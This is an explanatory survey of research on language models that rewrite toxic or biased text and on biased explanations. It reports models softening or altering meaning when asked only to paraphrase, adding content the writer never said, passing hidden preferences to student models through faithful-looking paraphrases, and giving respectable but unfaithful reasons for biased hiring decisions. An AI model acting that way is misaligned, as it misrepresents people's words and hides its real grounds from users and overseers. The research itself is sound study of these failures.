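Many replies make sense only alongside the message they answer. Yerukola, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Take This Out of Context!*, tested whether models rewrite replies better when they can read that message. They had two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-NeoX, rewrite replies with and without it. Annotators who could see the conversation compared the two versions of 90 highly toxic replies. They preferred the version written with context about 50% of the time and the one written without it about 20%.

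In one exchange, someone asks what people would do in a zombie apocalypse, and a user replies with a swear word and a joke about suicide. When the model rewrote the reply without seeing the question, it wrote "I am feeling overwhelmed and hopeless, so I'll die", which makes the joke look like a real crisis. When it could see the question, it wrote "I'd rather not think about a zombie apocalypse", which is much safer but drops the joke and doesn't answer the question.

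Context also makes it easier for a model to replace the reply altogether. When a user answered a complaint about a sore throat with a crude sexual joke, the rewriter that saw the complaint produced "I hope you feel better soon." This fits the conversation but keeps nothing of what the user said. Annotators found no significant difference between rewrites made with and without context in how well they kept the events and details of the original, so context mainly helped with preserving the intention and fitting the conversation.

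Similarity scores favour the rewrite made without context, because it stays closer to the source sentence. Yerukola and colleagues therefore proposed a score that also measures fit:

CtxSimFit = α × sim(s, y) + (1 − α) × fit(c, y).

Here, s is the source text, y is the rewrite and c is the preceding context. The first term compares the source and the rewrite using a language model's embeddings, and the second is BERT's estimate of the probability that y follows c. With α = 0.5, the score correlated at 0.82 with annotators' judgments of overall fit for detoxification. With α = 0.1 the correlation disappeared, and with α = 0.7 it was 0.38. The annotators judged fit, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the score would be low for a pleasant reply with the wrong content.

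Conversations with several turns are harder still to rewrite. A classifier rated 97% of GPT-4o's rewrites and 93% of Qwen-Max's as non-toxic on single sentences from the Chinese dataset, but less than 56% of either model's on multi-turn dialogues. Hostility in these dialogues often builds up over several messages, none of which may look very bad on its own. The drop is large, but only about 34 of the 1,556 examples were multi-turn dialogues, so the exact figures are uncertain.

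### Softening that nobody asked for

Dale and colleagues (2021) found that most insults were still insulting after an ordinary paraphraser rewrote them. Assistants trained to be polite behave differently. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues collected 23,347 web sentences containing slang, slurs and obscenities, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one three times. They prompted it only to paraphrase the sentence, without mentioning tone or offence.

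GPT-4o-mini refused 232 of the 70,041 requests. Linguists rated a sample of the originals and paraphrases on a four-point scale without knowing which were which. The table shows how often a paraphrase kept the same rating as its original and how far the rating moved on average. A negative average means the paraphrases were milder.

| Level of the original | Stayed at that level | Average change in steps |
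|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.70 |

The model clearly made offensive sentences milder. Random disagreement between raters would also move some sentences away from the extremes, because a taboo sentence can only move down and a formal one only up. But it would produce about as many moves up as down, and a statistical test ruled that out. The model also changed about half of the merely informal sentences, which had nothing offensive to remove.

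This helps someone who wants a detoxifier, but it is a problem for a journalist summarising threats, a moderator reviewing reports or a researcher studying slurs, because a paraphrase that looks faithful may understate what was said. In one example, GPT-4o-mini replaced a slur used as a greeting with "individual", which hides both the insult and the possibility that the writer meant the word affectionately.

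The effect also occurs with text that isn't offensive. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise human essays written in 2021, before language models were widely used. Even when told to make only grammar edits, the models changed the meaning significantly. In a separate experiment with people writing essays, extensive use of a language model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side on the question. The experiment didn't separate rewriting from other uses of the model, so rewriting may be only part of the cause. Still, the result suggests that softening can change a writer's position as well as their tone.

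### Hostile claims in milder words

The opposite failure is a rewrite that removes the rude words but keeps the hostility. Lai-Lopez and colleagues found that their system handled open swearing well, turning "right f***ing now" into "right now". It did much worse with hostility that didn't depend on a particular word. Given a message demanding to know the size of someone's breasts, it replaced a slang term with the standard one but kept the demand, so the message was still sexual harassment.

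Lai-Lopez and colleagues suggest "Tell me about yourself and I'll stop" as a better version. The wording is cleaner, but it replaces the demand with a different one and keeps the implied threat to continue. The original message probably can't be rewritten, because what the sender wants is itself offensive.

The system also turned a vulgar insult to New Zealanders into "New Zealanders need to get a mention". Lai-Lopez and colleagues think the rewrite left in an underlying stereotype. The rewrite seems closer to nonsense, since it contains no negative claim about New Zealanders and no longer conveys the writer's opinion of them.

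A rewriter may also remove only some of the offensive elements in a text. Dang and D'Elia found this in 6.7% of their system's Hinglish outputs. In Spanish and Chinese, the system missed some regional swear words.

A rewrite that removes rude words but keeps an accusation may do more harm than the original in one respect. Moderation software and readers both use rude words as a warning sign, so the calmer version can pass a filter that would have stopped the original, and may sound more credible. The studies here didn't test whether readers believe such rewrites more. The risk is greatest for prejudiced claims, which often contain no rude words to begin with.

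### Added content

A rewriter that rephrases whole sentences can add information. In El-Haj's study, three native Arabic speakers checked eight rewrites of each of 300 posts. They found new content in 12% to 18% of Gemini's rewrites, and in 13% of GPT-5's rewrites in Modern Standard Arabic and 24% to 25% of its rewrites in the dialects.

The dialect rewrites had to change both the tone and the variety of Arabic, which may explain why GPT-5 added more to them. GPT-5's dialect rewrites were also longer, averaging about 16 words, compared with 13 for the source posts and 11 for its formal rewrites.

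El-Haj notes that the annotators still judged most of these rewrites faithful, and concludes that the additions generally supplement the meaning. The numbers partly support this. Of GPT-5's Gulf Arabic rewrites, 25% added content but only 8% failed to preserve the meaning, so at least 16% added something and still passed. But even a harmless addition is something the writer didn't say, and if the rewrite appears under the writer's name, other users may hold the writer responsible for it.

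Such additions are hard to detect automatically. The rewrites' average similarity to their sources was about 0.93 for every variety, and none scored below 0.75, so all of them would have passed the usual similarity threshold. Moral advice, which Im and colleagues counted as partial refusal, is easier to spot because it is addressed to the writer instead of written in the writer's voice.

### Traits passed on through training

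A model trained on rewritten text can pick up something from the rewriter that isn't visible in the wording. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's traits from text unrelated to those traits. Researchers first showed this with number sequences, computer code and worked mathematics. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (March 2026), Gisler, He and Qiu tested whether it also happens with faithful paraphrases.

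The model that writes the text is called the teacher, and the model trained on it is the student. Both were GPT-4.1 nano. The experiment had five steps:

1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, such as statements about microscopes or software.
2. A teacher instructed to love a certain animal paraphrased each sentence about 15 times. A neutral teacher without that instruction did the same.
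3. A judge model scored how faithful each paraphrase was from 0 to 1, and a program discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. It also removed words connected with the animal.
4. One student trained on 10,000 paraphrases from the animal-loving teacher and another on 10,000 from the neutral one.
5. Each student answered 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times.

Gisler and colleagues then repeated the experiment for dolphins and eagles, using sentences that attacked the animal, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The table shows how much more often the first student chose the animal than the second did, in percentage points.

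| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences attacking the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

A student could learn to prefer dolphins from thousands of sentences criticising them. Students trained on the neutral teacher's versions of the same sentences showed no significant change, so frequent mention of dolphins doesn't explain the preference. A second judge rejected only 1% to 2% of the accepted paraphrases, and a search for telltale words found no obvious pattern. But no person checked how faithful the paraphrases were, so they may have differed subtly in meaning from the originals.

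Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. An instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activations in a fairly constant direction, which they calculate as

v = average over x of [h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)],

where x is a prompt and h the model's activations. This shift slightly changes the teacher's choice of words or numbers on every subject. A student that learns to imitate those choices acquires a similar shift, which then affects its answers about animals.

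Their main experiments used number sequences and other models, but they found the same pattern with paraphrases. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference it had acquired, so the shift explains much of the preference but not all of it. It also helps explain why results varied between animals. When adding v directly to a model's activations didn't change its favourite animal, training on the teacher's output generally didn't either.

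The effect seems to depend on the teacher and student being the same model, because different models represent the same idea in different ways. Gisler and colleagues tested only one model and only preferences for animals, and just two of the five preferences transferred strongly. The effect also comes from training, and the experiment gives no evidence that people, or models that only read a paraphrase, would take on the rewriter's preferences.

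This is therefore not a concern when a rewriter cleans up posts or answers for readers. It matters most when a developer gives a copy of a model special instructions or training, has it rewrite a corpus, and then trains the original model on the result. Shao and colleagues used a Qwen model to rewrite text for GPT2-XL, a combination that should carry much less risk. Since inspecting the rewritten text may not reveal the problem, Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

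## Rewriting biased statements

A biased statement can be polite, so a rewriter can't find the bias by looking for rude words. The headline "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician" contains no swear word or slur, but "exposed" implies that the accusation is true. Bias can also lie in a presupposition (something the writer takes for granted), in the choice of facts, or in the claim itself.

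| Where the bias lies | Biased text | Possible rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| A verb | Most of the gameplay is pilfered from DDR. | The gameplay is mostly based on DDR. |
| A presupposition | A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity. | Most lead programmers spend their careers in obscurity. |
| The choice of facts | The hostel, which opened a week before the burglary, houses forty refugees. | The hostel houses forty refugees. |
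| The claim | Women are not as good in STEM fields as men. | The speaker said that women are not as good in STEM fields as men. |

In the first two rows, changing a few words is enough. The third row is an invented example. Both facts in it may be true, and the rewriter would have to know whether the burglary was connected to the hostel. The fourth rewrite keeps the claim but attributes it to someone. That works in a news report about a speech, but not if the rewriter is editing the speaker's own post.

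The right rewrite can also depend on the facts. If an investigation had proved that a politician took bribes, "exposed as corrupt" would be accurate and "described as corrupt" would understate what happened. Detoxification seldom has this problem, because an insult is rude whether or not the target deserves it.

### Learning from Wikipedia's editors

Wikipedia requires its editors to write from a neutral point of view, which includes not stating opinions as facts. Editors can still report opinions, since the policy text quoted in *WETBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text on Wikipedia, calls for including every verifiable view that carries enough weight.

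When Wikipedia editors correct a slanted sentence, the page history keeps both versions. Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) used such pairs to build the first parallel corpus of biased language, described in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*. They searched 423,823 revisions whose editors gave neutrality as the reason, and discarded those that changed several sentences, rewrote more than half the words, fixed spelling or added references. This left 181,496 pairs, with about four changed words each.

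Pryzant and colleagues labelled 500 pairs by hand. In 58% the problem was slanted wording, such as "pilfered". In 25% the wording made a claim seem more or less certain than it should, as when a book was said to be "revealing" a conspiracy and the editor changed this to "alleging". Another 12% made an assumption about a group, and 6% had nothing to do with bias. Pryzant told Synced (2019), an AI news site, that some of the noise came from edit wars, in which two editors keep tagging each other's changes as biased.

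Pryzant and colleagues trained two rewriters on about 54,000 pairs in which the editor had changed or deleted a single word. The first, MODULAR, has a detector that estimates the probability p_i that word i is biased. An encoder-decoder then rewrites the sentence, using

h′_i = h_i + p_i v,

where h_i is the encoder's vector for the word and v is a learned vector that marks words for changing. A word with p_i = 0.9 gets almost all of v, and one with p_i = 0.02 gets almost none, so the decoder tends to copy it. The second rewriter, CONCURRENT, uses BERT as its encoder and has no separate detector.

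Crowd workers compared originals and rewrites without knowing which was which. In the table, a lower bias score means the rewrite was less biased than the original, and the meaning score ranges from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different).

| | Same edit as the Wikipedia editor | Bias | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the suspect word | 38% | −0.32 | 1.11 |
| MODULAR | 46% | −0.47 | 1.00 |
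| CONCURRENT | 45% | −0.42 | 0.76 |
| The editors' own corrections | 100% | −0.55 | 1.13 |

The editors removed the most bias and changed the meaning most, which suggests that the raters counted the slant as part of the sentence's meaning. A rewriter with a perfect score for preserving meaning would probably leave bias in.

The share of edits that exactly match a human editor's understates how good the rewriters are, because a sentence can have several acceptable corrections. Pryzant and colleagues examined 50 errors. In 42% of them, the model had made a different edit from the editor's, and four fifths of those edits were acceptable. But in another 38%, the model had changed nothing.

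MODULAR also lets a user choose which word to change. When the user selected "massacre", MODULAR replaced it with "incident", which sounds calmer but leaves out the fact that people died.

### Correcting more than one word

Single-word edits make up only about a quarter of the corrections in the corpus, and are probably the easiest. Madanagopal and Caverlee (2023), in *Reinforced Sequence Training based Subjective Bias Correction*, trained BART on longer edits as well. They estimate that more than 15% of the editors' corrections to sentences with several biased phrases still contain bias, so they continued the training with a reward:

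R = α × neutrality + β × similarity + γ × fluency.

The neutrality classifier was also trained on other kinds of text, such as political speeches and product reviews. An ordinary similarity score drops when a sentence loses its slant, so the researchers trained their own score on Wikipedia pairs to ignore differences in tone.

The rewards raised BART's neutrality score from 53% to 66%. The increase probably overstates the improvement, because the same classifier seems to have provided both the reward and the score. Human ratings of bias improved less, from −0.42 to −0.49, and the rewrites changed the meaning slightly more. The method did help with sentences that had several biased phrases, leaving at least one in 18% of them, compared with 37% for a retrained version of CONCURRENT.

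### Large models and Wikipedia's rules

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested how well three general language models, GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium, apply the neutrality policy. The models first classified sentences as either biased originals or editors' corrections. Even with the best prompt, they were right only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the text of the policy to the prompt made no significant difference.

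The models relied heavily on strong adjectives and nouns. They flagged a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, although the sentence only described the advertisement.

Ashkinaze and colleagues then had GPT-4 correct 200 sentences that editors had identified as biased. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words the editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. It made an average of 13.9 word changes per sentence, compared with 3.8 for the editors. The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 mostly added them. For example, where an editor only deleted "unfortunately", GPT-4 also reworded the rest of the sentence.

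In a separate test, 147 Americans compared the two versions without knowing who had written them, and chose GPT-4's as the more neutral 70% of the time. GPT-4's smoother grammar may have influenced them. They were ordinary readers, and Wikipedia editors might judge differently because they would have to check every extra change.

Sun, Xu and Li (2026) gave models more help in *Beyond Similarity*, which used 107 sentences from the noticeboard where Wikipedia editors discuss neutrality disputes. They split the 15,000-word policy into more than a hundred short rules, each with a condition and an action. A model checked the conditions one by one and passed only the relevant actions to the rewriter. The table shows the share of sentences in which the rewrite fixed the problem and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well it preserved the content.

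| | DeepSeek-V4, fixed | DeepSeek-V4, content | Qwen3-30B, fixed | Qwen3-30B, content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 32.7% | 4.70 | 6.5% | 4.94 |
| All the rules | 63.5% | 4.24 | 62.6% | 3.99 |
| Only the rules that apply | 68.2% | 4.13 | 64.5% | 3.70 |

Giving the models the rules made a large difference, unlike in the 2024 detection test. Choosing the relevant rules helped DeepSeek fix only five more sentences and Qwen two more, which could be chance. Content preservation fell at each step, so the models lost some of the content in making the sentences more neutral.

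A language model scored the rewrites, and two people who rated 40 cases ranked the methods in the same order. But Sun and colleagues did not compare the rewrites with what Wikipedia's editors finally agreed on, so the results don't show how many of the rewrites editors would accept. Editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) complained that model output often violates site policies, including neutrality, and said they revised it heavily before using it.

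### Changing how much a character acts

A story can be biased in how it portrays people, for example when women mostly wait and wish while men decide and act. The system in *POWERTRANSFORMER* (2020) rewrites sentences to change a character's agency, their capacity to act intentionally and affect the world. If a character called Mey daydreams about a medical career, the system might write that she "pursued her dream" instead.

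There were no parallel pairs for this task, so the model learned from two exercises:

1. A program hides the verbs that signal high or low agency in a sentence. The model restores the original, given a code for its agency level.
2. The program hides the same kinds of verbs, but the model has to write a paraphrase of the sentence at a given agency level.

The training data were about 11,000 sentences from short stories and 45,000 pairs of paraphrased film and TV subtitles. To rewrite a sentence, the user gives the code for the desired level, and the decoder raises the scores of verbs at that level.

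The model reached the desired level of agency 30% of the time after training on paraphrases alone, 77% after both exercises, and 89% with the raised verb scores. These figures were calculated with the same list of verbs used to steer the model, but human judges also thought the full system was best at achieving the requested agency. They preferred the version without raised verb scores for preserving meaning.

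These rewrites often change what happened. For example, "Allie was failing science class" became "allie was taking science class". A novelist might accept that change, but it would be false in a school report. *POWERTRANSFORMER* treats such changes as part of the task, on the grounds that a faithful paraphrase would keep the bias.

The researchers also rewrote the descriptions of female characters in 767 film scripts. In the originals, male characters had significantly more agency than female ones. After rewriting, the female characters had much more agency than the male ones. A writer who wanted equal portrayals would have to rewrite fewer sentences or choose a lower level of agency for some of them.

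### Hiding a personal attribute

A reference letter can reveal an applicant's gender through its choice of praise, even without a name or pronoun. He, Majumder and McAuley (2021), in *Detect and Perturb*, tried to remove such clues. They worked with 29,170 reference letters for applicants to a graduate programme, and the system rewrote each sentence in three steps:

1. A classifier that predicts the applicant's gender identifies the words it relied on most, and the program masks them.
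2. BART fills the gaps.
3. While BART is writing, the program repeatedly adjusts its internal state so that the classifier can no longer tell which gender is more likely.

The third step reduces the loss

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(a | y),

where y is the rewrite and the sum runs over the n possible values a of the attribute. With two genders and predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 1.20. It is lowest, at 0.69, when both probabilities are 0.5.

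The classifier's accuracy fell from 92% on the original sentences to 52% on the rewrites, close to guessing. Masking and refilling alone reduced accuracy only to 75%, partly because BART could replace "girl" with "man". Adjusting BART's state without masking reduced it to 50%, but the output had little to do with the source text. With both masking and adjustment, "this lovely girl really popular" became "this young student really shine".

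The system was less successful at hiding nationality. A classifier's accuracy at predicting it fell from 75% to 52%, still well above the 25% expected from random guessing among the four groups. To check that useful information survived, He and colleagues trained another classifier to predict who was admitted. Its accuracy was 63% before and after rewriting to remove signs of gender. This is a weak test, because the classifier was wrong on more than a third of the originals, so rewriting could remove a lot of useful information without lowering its accuracy.

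He et al. warn that removing bias can also remove meaningful information. For example, if the tool removes "popular" because the word is more common in letters about women, an applicant loses a true and possibly relevant compliment. The researchers suggest that letter writers use the tool on their own drafts.

### Gender-fair rewriting

Earlier gender-fair rewriters learned from ordinary sentences paired with gender-fair versions that a program had produced, for example by changing "she knows" to "they know". This works reasonably well in English but is much harder in German, where many nouns have a gendered form. "Leiter", for instance, can mean a leader or a ladder, and only the first meaning needs a gender-fair form.

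*Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text* (Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues, 2023) reversed the direction by collecting sentences that people had already written in gender-fair language and using a program to generate biased versions of them. Gender-fair nouns clearly refer to people, so the program doesn't have to identify which nouns do. Any mistakes it makes end up in the source text, and the model still learns to produce sentences written by people.

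For German, they used the bias of existing translation systems to create sentence pairs. When they translated gender-fair German into English and back, about 90% of the gender-fair forms came back as masculine ones. They put these masculine words into the original sentences, so the two sentences in each pair differed only in those words. This produced 8.8 million pairs. They also made extra examples with more feminine and singular forms.

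The word error rate measures how far a text is from the reference, as a percentage of its words. On one English test set, it was 10.7% before rewriting, 0.43% with the new method and 0.42% with the old one. In German, rewriting lowered it from 20.6% to 13.2%, which is still high but better than the 15.0% from an elaborate system of handwritten rules.

In a survey, 294 volunteers rated how gender-fair six German paragraphs were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 1.79, the model's rewrites 2.93 and human rewrites 3.98. When asked about errors in gender-fair texts, 68% said they would not prefer an error-free text in the generic masculine to a gender-fair one with errors. Amrhein and colleagues recruited the volunteers through groups opposed to gender discrimination, so the results don't show what German speakers in general would prefer.

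### UnBias-Plus

*UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, June 2026) is a toolkit meant to let users check each edit. It has two Qwen models trained to mark biased phrases in a text and give each phrase a type, a severity score, a reason and a suggested replacement. The models also rewrite the whole text.

The toolkit was tested on 175 biased and 175 unbiased samples from a collection of news text that had not been used for training. GPT-4o-mini scored most of the results.

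| | Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias removed | 57.5% | 60.6% |
| Biased words found | 85% | 71% |
| Quality of phrase replacements (out of 5) | 3.88 | 3.58 |
| Unbiased text recognised (out of 5) | 3.44 | 4.16 |
| Needless rewriting avoided (out of 5) | 3.97 | 4.44 |
| Made-up content | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The smaller model found more of the biased words, but it was also more likely to rewrite unbiased text. A journalist who reviews every suggestion might prefer this model, since a bad suggestion is easy to reject. The larger model would be safer where edits take effect automatically.

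However, finding more biased words did not lead to removing more bias. The larger model removed slightly more bias while leaving more unbiased text alone, so a developer doesn't always have to choose between the two. Both models left about 40% of the bias in place. Radwan and colleagues report no results for an untrained model with a good prompt, so it isn't clear how much their training helped.

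### Disagreement about what is neutral

People can agree that a text should be neutral and still disagree about the wording. One Wikipedia correction changed "holy" to "personal" in the sentence "Marriage is a holy union of individuals". Some readers will think the original presents a religious belief as fact, while others will think "personal" replaces it with a secular one. Attributing the belief to a particular religion might satisfy both, but the rewriter would need to know which religion the writer meant.

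Another correction changed "Arab militants" to "Arab forces", to match "Jewish forces" earlier in the sentence. Some readers will find the matching terms fairer, but others will object if they think the two groups were different in kind. A rewriter can't tell from the sentence alone whether the same word suits both groups.

A single verb can change how much doubt a sentence expresses. Pryzant and colleagues' models changed "Zuckerberg claims" to "Zuckerberg says" or "stated", presumably because "claims" can suggest doubt. GPT-4 added doubt to a sentence about a herbal medicine clinic, changing "can treat" many conditions to "claims to treat". A Wikipedia editor had written "treats". Ashkinaze and colleagues thought GPT-4's version was arguably closer to the policy because it did not present the treatment as effective. Each choice is defensible if the degree of doubt fits the evidence, and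 judging that again requires facts from outside the sentence.

A rewriter trained on Wikipedia also learns the style of an encyclopedia. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) warns that classifiers trained on Wikipedia edits may mistake a different style for bias. It advises against using them to compare Wikipedia with other sources unless researchers first test them on those sources. A rewriter could make the same mistake with a newspaper column, where readers expect opinions.

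### From toxicity to bias

The closest tests of whether detoxification methods also work on bias are those of MaRCo and XDetox on microaggressions. Both methods worked to some extent, although human judges did not rate whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. Microaggressions are still offensive remarks, so the results may not extend to biased text such as slanted headlines.

Retraining part of a method can also let it transfer to a new task. Earlier researchers had used PPLM, which adjusts a language model's internal state during decoding, to reduce toxicity. *POWERTRANSFORMER* tested a version of PPLM that reached the desired agency level 13% of the time, compared with 86% for the new system. When He and colleagues adapted PPLM to hide gender, they got much better results, but they also used a new classifier, a different goal and masking.

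Even a rewriter trained to remove bias doesn't always work on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Pryzant and colleagues tested their two Wikipedia rewriters on political writing. The table shows the raters' bias scores, where lower is better.

| | MODULAR | CONCURRENT |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| Partisan books and magazines | −0.51 | −0.18 |
| Partisan headlines | −0.51 | −0.39 |
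| Donald Trump's campaign speeches | −0.56 | −0.13 (not significant) |

MODULAR, which has a separate detector, removed about as much bias as before, while CONCURRENT removed much less from the books and speeches. But MODULAR's edits made the text less fluent and less faithful to the original meaning. For example, it changed "Activists have filed a lawsuit" to "Critics of it have filed a lawsuit", which is clumsy and not obviously more neutral.

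Another approach is to train on toxicity and bias together. For *Developing Safe and Responsible Large Language Models*, Raza, Bamgbose and colleagues (2024) had volunteers label 20,000 texts from news and social media and write harmless versions of the unsafe ones. Some of these rewrites replace the writer's view with its opposite. "I hate it when people speak Spanish in America. Speak English!" became "It's important to respect linguistic diversity in America." The sentence about women in STEM from the start of this section became "People of all genders can excel in STEM fields." A model trained on such pairs will learn to change the opinion a text expresses, even if many people would prefer the new one.

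None of these studies tested a ParaDetox-trained model on the Wikipedia corpus. Such a model would probably leave most sentences unchanged, because it has learned to edit rude words and the corpus contains few. The studies also did not test a Wikipedia-trained rewriter on microaggressions.

The most useful experiment would be to train three copies of the same model, one on toxic pairs, one on biased pairs and one on a mixture, with the same number of pairs for each, and then compare all three with a current general model given the neutrality rules in its prompt. The test set would need both biased and unbiased sentences, and raters with different political views would have to judge meaning separately from bias.

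## Rewriting biased explanations

Unlike a standalone biased statement, a biased explanation accompanies a decision, and people read it to learn what led to that decision. Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen applicants for a job in personnel, and the model rejects a man named Daniel. It might write, "Men are rarely good listeners, so I would not interview him." Or it might write, "Most of his experience is with small firms, so I would not interview him", even though the same résumé gets an interview under the name Danielle.

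Both explanations are biased. The first states a prejudice. The second is unfaithful because it gives a respectable reason and omits what actually led the model to its answer.

A rewriter could change the first explanation to "He may not suit a job that involves a lot of listening, so I would not interview him." This removes the generalisation about men, but Daniel still doesn't get an interview. He may even be worse off, because he could have used the original sentence in a complaint. A rewriter would find nothing to remove in the second explanation, because it is polite, it concerns the job, and the remark about small firms may be true.

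The wording alone doesn't show whether a prejudice affected the decision. If the model would have rejected Danielle too, even the remark about men may be unfaithful, since it gives a reason that made no difference to the decision.

### Passages that annotators marked as biased

In *Analyzing the Limits of Self-Supervision in Handling Bias in Language*, Bauer, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021) tested whether language models could remove the bias from 437 "rationales". Each rationale is the part of a Reddit comment that annotators marked as their grounds for labelling the comment abusive towards a group. No model wrote the rationales and they don't explain a decision, so the study is only indirect evidence about the explanations that models give for their own decisions.

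Crowd workers first wrote an unbiased version of each passage. A second group checked these versions and gave feedback, and a third revised the ones that had failed. The test passages went through checking and revision twice. The instructions were to replace slurs with neutral terms, remove negative associations with the group, and separate stated facts from assumed motives. For example, a worker rewriting "they voted for the ban because they all hate foreigners" would keep the vote and drop the claim about what everyone in the group feels.

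The two models, GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, had no training for the task. Bauer and colleagues tried 54 wordings of the prompt, written as instructions, questions, or sentences for the model to complete. They also tried prompts without a task description. The prompts contained up to 20 worked examples. The table gives the average token F1, which works like the ChrF score but counts shared tokens instead of runs of characters.

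| Prompt | GPT-Neo, no examples | GPT-Neo, 20 examples | GPT-J, no examples | GPT-J, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 10.6 | 27.9 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| Question | 16.4 | 31.2 | 27.2 | 27.9 |
| Sentence to complete | 13.3 | 30.6 | 11.5 | 24.2 |
| No task description | 9.2 | 28.2 | 8.2 | 24.9 |

Copying the biased passage unchanged would have scored 49.9, higher than any of these averages or those for 5 and 10 examples, because the human rewrites kept much of the original wording. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the larger model did better. It did for instructions and questions without examples, but with 20 examples the smaller model scored higher on every kind of prompt.

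Most of GPT-J's outputs were paraphrases that kept the bias, such as "the libs want you dead if you're not full left wing", which replaced the original's "progressive" with "left wing". GPT-J was better at replacing slurs than at removing hostile claims. In one case it replaced a slur with "transgender" but kept the claim that reporters should be called by that word, which still uses the group's name as an insult. Some outputs were harmless but unrelated to the original, including one that turned a sexist slogan into a remark about iPhones. Bauer and colleagues don't report how many outputs fell into each category.

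Naming the kind of bias in the prompt, as in "remove bias targeting gender", didn't help either model. This may be because the models barely recognised bias. In a separate test, GPT-Neo classified comments as biased or not with a best accuracy of 53%, compared with 51% for always answering "no".

A search found no repeat of this experiment with current models. Current models would almost certainly do better, since recent ones can correct many of the slanted sentences that Wikipedia's editors dispute. But even if a model rewrote the remark about men better, Daniel would still not get an interview.

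### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Editing an explanation can affect the decision if the model hasn't made it yet. Many models write a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before the answer, and each step can influence what follows. *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) uses this in a prompt that shows a model a question and a draft of the reasoning, and asks for specific suggestions for refining the reasoning if it could lead to a stereotyped answer.

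Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, came closest to a direct test of cleaned-up reasoning. They used BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, many of which the text gives too little information to answer. In one, a grandfather and granddaughter are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. A model that answers "the grandfather" has relied on a stereotype about age. The experiment had three steps:

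1. Small versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered the questions and wrote out their reasoning.
2. GPT-4o scored each step of the reasoning from 0 (no bias) to 4 (extreme bias), and a program deleted every step that scored above 0.
3. A second model read either the full reasoning or the remaining steps and answered the question.

Wu and colleagues used only questions the reasoning model had got wrong, and sorted them by whether the second model had answered them correctly on its own. The table shows the second model's accuracy.

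| Second model | Its original answer | With the full reasoning | With biased steps deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | 5.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Right | 16.0% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong | 2.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Wrong | 1.7% | 54.3% |

The gains are large, but the design favours deletion. All the reasoning had led to a wrong answer, so removing almost any part of it could help. GPT-4o was also given the correct answer while scoring, so it may have marked steps as biased because they pointed to the wrong one. Deleting the same number of steps at random would have shown how much of the gain came from removing bias. In the first two rows, the second model had answered every question correctly without any reasoning, so even the cleaned reasoning lowered its accuracy.

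The experiment also tested deletion, which is simpler than paraphrase. A paraphrase could still suggest the wrong answer in milder words, for example by changing "old people can't use phones" to "he may have had less experience with the app". The second model might then choose the grandfather anyway.

Unbiased reasoning doesn't guarantee an unbiased answer either. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured bias in the reasoning and answers of five models on BBQ, and the correlation between the two was below 0.6 in most cases. Still, adding unbiased reasoning to the prompt made all five models' answers less biased, and adding biased reasoning made them more biased. Another model, Llama 3 70B, labeled which reasoning was biased, so the correlation partly depends on its labels.

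A more recent method has the model revise its own work. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapts five techniques that psychologists use to reduce stereotyping in people, and compares three ways of teaching them to a model: examples in the prompt, fine-tuning, and guided revision of its own response. Across three models and five bias benchmarks, the two approaches with the best average ranks were guided revision alone and guided revision combined with fine-tuning. Guided revision also reduced bias by up to 14.8% on kinds of prejudice it hadn't covered. However, a model can improve on these benchmarks without giving a more accurate account of how it reached its answers.

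### Decisions with nothing to rewrite

The second kind of biased explanation, the remark about small firms, has appeared in hiring experiments. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen real résumés that differed only in signs of race and gender. Every prompt warned against discrimination, and the warnings worked until the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

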